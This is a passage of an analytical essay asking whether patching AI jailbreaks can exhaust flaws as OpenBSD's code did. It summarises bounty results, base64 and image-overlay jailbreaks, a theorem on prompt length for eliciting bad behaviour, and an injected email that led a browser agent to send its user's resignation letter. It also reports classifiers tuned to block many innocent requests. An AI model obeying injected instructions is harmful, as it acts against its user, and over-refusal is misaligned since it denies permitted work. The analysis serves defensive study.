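The gains were also uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) puts the time at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant than weaker ones. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their safeguards. That gives optimists some encouragement, because it means patching has an effect, but progress on one kind of request does not protect against other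 kinds.

### Fable 5 and its patches

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has advanced hacking abilities, with a much broader set of classifiers. If a request appears to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the classifiers pass it to a weaker model. According to SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, a public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked on particular, simpler tasks, but no universal one. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions found no jailbreaks.

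Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours is weaker evidence than it seems. If they were as easy to find in Fable 5 as in the 2025 demonstration, at one per 3,700 hours, a bounty of this size would still miss them about three times in four. Anthropic reports stronger evidence: governments, outside groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours in total on the safeguards without finding one. But it also says in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic claims only to have made jailbreaks costlier. It says that preventing universal ones completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

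Part of that difficulty comes from refusing a larger number of harmless requests. At launch, the Fable 5 classifiers intervened in up to 5% of sessions, and Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably innocent. Blocking more requests makes jailbreaks harder to find but doesn't fix the classifiers' mistakes. The 2025 prototype, with its 44% refusal rate, was an extreme case.

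Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that by the end of June the company had trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. This supports the claim that developers can retrain quickly. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could do everything the technique had obtained from Fable 5, which fits the optimists' view that remaining jailbreaks are often minor. But the 99% applies to one technique, and the company expects people to find more. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that an updated biology classifier flags far fewer harmless requests than the launch version did, so false alarms need not keep growing with each patch.

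Counting jailbreaks is as hard as counting OpenBSD's vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a hacker's claim to have broken the model soon after launch. Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak. The company has since drafted a severity scale with its partners, on which a jailbreak gets the lowest grade if it gives the attacker nothing beyond what other available tools offer. The number of jailbreaks graded severe could therefore fall without any patch, because other tools had caught up.

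Later models have not improved in every respect. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak at the top grade, "critical", in its tests of Fable 5.1. But Mythos 5.1, its counterpart with fewer safeguards, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenBSD's repairs stay in the code from one release to the next. An AI developer can likewise keep a classifier when it replaces the model, but it has to train the new model to refuse harmful requests and test it again.

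## AI systems: the case that patching does not converge

AI models change much faster than the old OpenBSD code did, which is one of several reasons to doubt that patching will ever run out of flaws to fix. A stock of flaws runs down dependably only under four conditions. Ozment and Schechter did not list them, but they follow from how depletion works, and OpenBSD met them only in part:

1. The system stays largely fixed. The study ensured this by following only the code already in version 2.3, which made up at least 61% of version 3.7.
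2. People can tell flaws apart and count them. This mostly held, because an OpenBSD flaw is in particular lines of code, though the researchers had to merge related flaws and count bundled repairs as one.
3. A fix removes a flaw for good and adds few new ones. OpenBSD's repairs carry over from release to release. But the study could not show that they added few flaws, because it would have assigned any flaw that a repair introduced to a later version.
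4. The search does not weaken. Nobody measured this for OpenBSD, and the surge of finds in 2026 suggests that earlier searches had missed a good deal.

Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and repairs remove a tenth of the remaining flaws each month. If nothing else changes, about 280 are left after a year and two after five years. If changes to the system also add 50 flaws a month, the number falls towards 500 and stays there, because repairs then remove only as many flaws as the changes add. Doubling the repair rate only lowers that level to 250.

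### A system that keeps changing

Developers retrain or replace AI models within months, and new abilities can bring new flaws. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. Larger models can often read base64, a scheme for writing data as letters and digits, so an attacker can hide a harmful request in it. This attack doesn't work on a smaller model that cannot decode the request. One model that accepted images usually refused illegal requests when the team typed them, but often complied when the team laid the instructions over a picture. A successful attack can also do more damage when the model has tools that let it send email or run code.

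Old jailbreaks may also still work on new models. The closest evidence is from *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models on 15,314 harmful prompts from public datasets. An automated judge classed about 5% of the 122,512 answers as unsafe answers to the harmful request. The researchers kept the 50 clearest failures for each model, and 68 of the 309 distinct prompts in this set had worked on at least two models. Public prompts can therefore still work. But the study did not follow any model through successive versions, so it cannot show whether a jailbreak comes back after a developer has repaired it.

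Optimists can reply that a filter need not change when the model does. A classifier that looks for weapons instructions should work about as well whichever model wrote them, at least if they are in plain language. But if a new model can write in a code that an older classifier cannot read, an attacker could ask for the answer in that code, and the developer would have to update the filter too. New abilities also create new subjects to screen, as hacking did for Fable 5.

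### One weakness, many wordings

Many different inputs can trigger a single software flaw, but a programmer can trace them all to the same faulty lines and count one flaw. Nobody can do this for most jailbreaks. If an attacker can replace each of ten words in a request with either of two synonyms, the request has 3^10, or 59,049, possible wordings. If each wording counts as a separate jailbreak, there are too many for them ever to run out. Families of similar jailbreaks might run out, but nobody knows how many families there are or where one ends and the next begins.

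Bullwinkel and colleagues note that after a prompt has drawn out a harmful answer, testers often do not know how likely it is to work again, why it worked, or how much harm the answer would do. They contrast this with ordinary vulnerabilities, which people can usually reproduce, explain and grade by severity. The contrast is slightly overstated, since OpenBSD's developers often repair a bug without working out how serious it is. Still, searchers cannot use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many flaws remain unless they can tell when two jailbreaks exploit the same flaw.

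Someone optimistic about patching does not need a count of flaws if one repair can fix a whole family of them, as Anthropic's redesigned classifier seems to have done for two classes of attack. Researchers can test how far a repair extends beyond the example that prompted it.

### How far a repair reaches

Canesse and colleagues ran such a test on four small models, using the 50 failures they had collected for each. For every failure, a language model wrote 19 harmful variants: paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. It also wrote ten harmless requests, five that shared the original's structure and five that shared its alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the harmless requests.

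All four repairs were forms of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs to push it towards refusing. AST pushes equally hard on every request. CAST pushes only when the activity resembles what harmful prompts produce, and AlphaSteer and AdaSteer adjust the push to each request. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Repair | Harmful wordings refused | Harmless requests answered |
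|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |

Even without a repair, the models refused 30% of the harmful wordings, although each closely resembled a request that had worked. Small changes in wording can therefore determine whether a jailbreak succeeds, which makes it hard to say where one flaw ends and another begins.

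The repairs reached well beyond single prompts, as optimists would expect, but even AST let through about one harmful wording in ten. If those gaps are spread evenly, an attacker who rewords a request at random needs about ten tries. AST also made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. Those refusals are not new jailbreaks, but they limit how strongly a developer can apply the repairs. General tests can miss this damage. CAST lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, by only 0.07 percentage points, but it cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered by 26 points. The trade-off also appeared on Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, though AlphaSteer refused the largest number of harmful wordings there and AST did less harm to ordinary use.

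These results cover one kind of repair. Filters and retraining might do better, and a filter that checks the answer has an advantage because rewording a question does not necessarily disguise the answer. The experiment also did not apply repairs one after another. Canesse and colleagues leave interference between many repairs to future work, and Arif and colleagues had already seen a later patch partly undo an earlier one.

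### Behaviours that training makes rare

Training usually makes a harmful behaviour less likely without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions this is not enough. They treat a language model as a mixture of two parts, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly:

model = α × (badly behaved part) + (1 − α) × (well-behaved part)

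α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a behaviour score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The badly behaved part has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever the prompt.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. If someone keeps drawing sentences from the badly behaved part, each new one is, on average, more typical of that part than of the other by at least a fixed amount, β, on a logarithmic scale.

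Then for any small margin ε, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) × [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

In the proof, a prompt typical of the badly behaved part makes that part a better explanation of the text so far, so the model gives it more weight in choosing what comes next. Suppose that α is about one in 66 million and β is 5. Each sentence of the prompt then multiplies the odds in favour of the badly behaved part by about 148, so the odds reach about seven to one after four sentences. If a patch made the behaviour 148 times rarer, the attacker would need only one more sentence to overcome it.

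These values are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. With ε at 0.1, those ranges give prompts of about one to seven sentences. In an experiment on a chat version of Llama 2, prompts generated by a copy trained to behave badly made the model behave badly too after about three sentences, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. The researchers also saw signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt an attacker needs. They leave this as a conjecture.

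The theorem's guarantee would disappear if training removed a behaviour completely, because α would then be zero. It would also weaken or fail if the two parts became harder to tell apart as the prompt grew. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the parts from a real model, so they used specially trained copies instead, and they tested traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The scores apply to the next sentence, and the theorem does not guarantee the long, accurate answers that a weapon-maker needs. Bullwinkel and colleagues go beyond the theorem when they write that some long enough prompt will elicit any output that a model has a non-zero chance of producing.

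The theorem also does not settle what happens when a separate filter guards the model. Wolf and colleagues analysed a related defence, in which the developer generates n answers and shows the user the best-behaved one. Even with perfect scoring, the attacker needs only ln(n)/β more sentences in the prompt, which is less than one sentence for 100 answers when β is 5. But that defence always shows the user an answer, whereas a filter can block them all. A perfect filter would leave the combined system with no badly behaved part, so the theorem would not apply. Real filters make mistakes, as the universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's classifiers show, but the theorem does not guarantee that a harmful answer can get past any particular filter. It is therefore a strong argument against relying on refusal training alone, but a much weaker one against layered defences.

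### Prompt injection and stronger searches

Some developers and security officials doubt that anyone will find a complete fix for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from tests of the company's web browser, whose AI agent can act for the user. A malicious email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter.

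OpenAI found this attack with a language model it had trained, by trial and error, to attack the agent. The attacking model generates an injection, receives a simulation of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the attack before making a final attempt. It found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports, and OpenAI then trained the agent to resist them. The company still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but expects that repeatedly finding and fixing weaknesses will keep making the agent harder to exploit.

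*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why a complete fix for prompt injection may be impossible. In it, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by marking the user's text as data, which the database will then never treat as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given. Blocking known phrases does not help much, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C therefore recommends limiting the damage an attack can do. For example, a model that is reading a stranger's email should have no more power to act than the stranger would.

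Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They say that securing AI systems will never be finished and that repairs can introduce new risks, but they recommend repeated cycles of breaking and fixing, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They expect prompt injection to come largely under control, as has the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a leading security problem in the early 2000s. David C's argument weakens that comparison, because he puts buffer overflows among the flaws that engineers can prevent by separating data from instructions. The two sources differ less in practice, since both rely heavily on safer design around the model. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and then declined as developers adopted better defaults and methods. This did not require finding every instance. A similar change of design might do more for AI systems than any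 number of individual patches. All three sources date from 2025, so they do not cover the models and defences of 2026.

AI developers come closer to meeting the condition on search than OpenBSD's did, because automated attackers keep improving. Defences that withstand fixed sets of known attacks often fail when testers adapt their attacks to them. If the system stayed fixed and repairs lasted, a stronger search would use up the flaws sooner. Otherwise, stronger search may help attackers as much as defenders. Microsoft has published an automated testing tool, PyRIT, which can jailbreak a target with the help of AI models that have no safeguards. OpenAI argues that a developer can search better than outsiders because it has more computing power and can see the agent's private reasoning.

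### Whether a high cost of attack is enough

The optimists' best reply to all these objections is that safety does not require zero flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of practical security as making an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. That standard is sensible for fraud and theft, where most attackers give up when the money no longer justifies the work. It fits less well when the attacker wants to kill many people and does not care about profit.

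The standard also depends on how many people try and how much harm one success does. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to get a model's help with an attack, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. If patches make each success ten times less likely, the yearly chance falls to about 10%. That would be excellent if each success meant one stolen bank account, but intolerable if it meant an epidemic. Real attackers are not independent, since one can publish a jailbreak for the others to use. But a developer may catch the first user and close the gap, and a jailbreak is only one step towards a working weapon.

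Better AI can also make attacks easier after patching has made them harder. In the same example, if automated tools led ten times as many people to try, the yearly chance would return to 63% even though every patch still worked. Patching reduces the risk over time only if it increases the effort an attack takes faster than better tools reduce it.

Anthropic has acted on a similar concern. In September 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November the company paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The aim is for safety and security measures to keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced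 AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic separately announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model. It may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

The pause gives the optimists some support, because it would make little sense if Anthropic thought its filters could not get better. It also implies that the company did not consider the filters good enough for the general release of its next models. Amodei does not expect to reduce the risks to zero, but thinks the right choices can make them very small. Holding back a release gives developers time to repair a system before the public can attack it, which moves AI a little closer to the fixed code that Ozment and Schechter studied. But it does not stop other companies from releasing stronger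 models, which attackers could use to search for flaws in existing ones.
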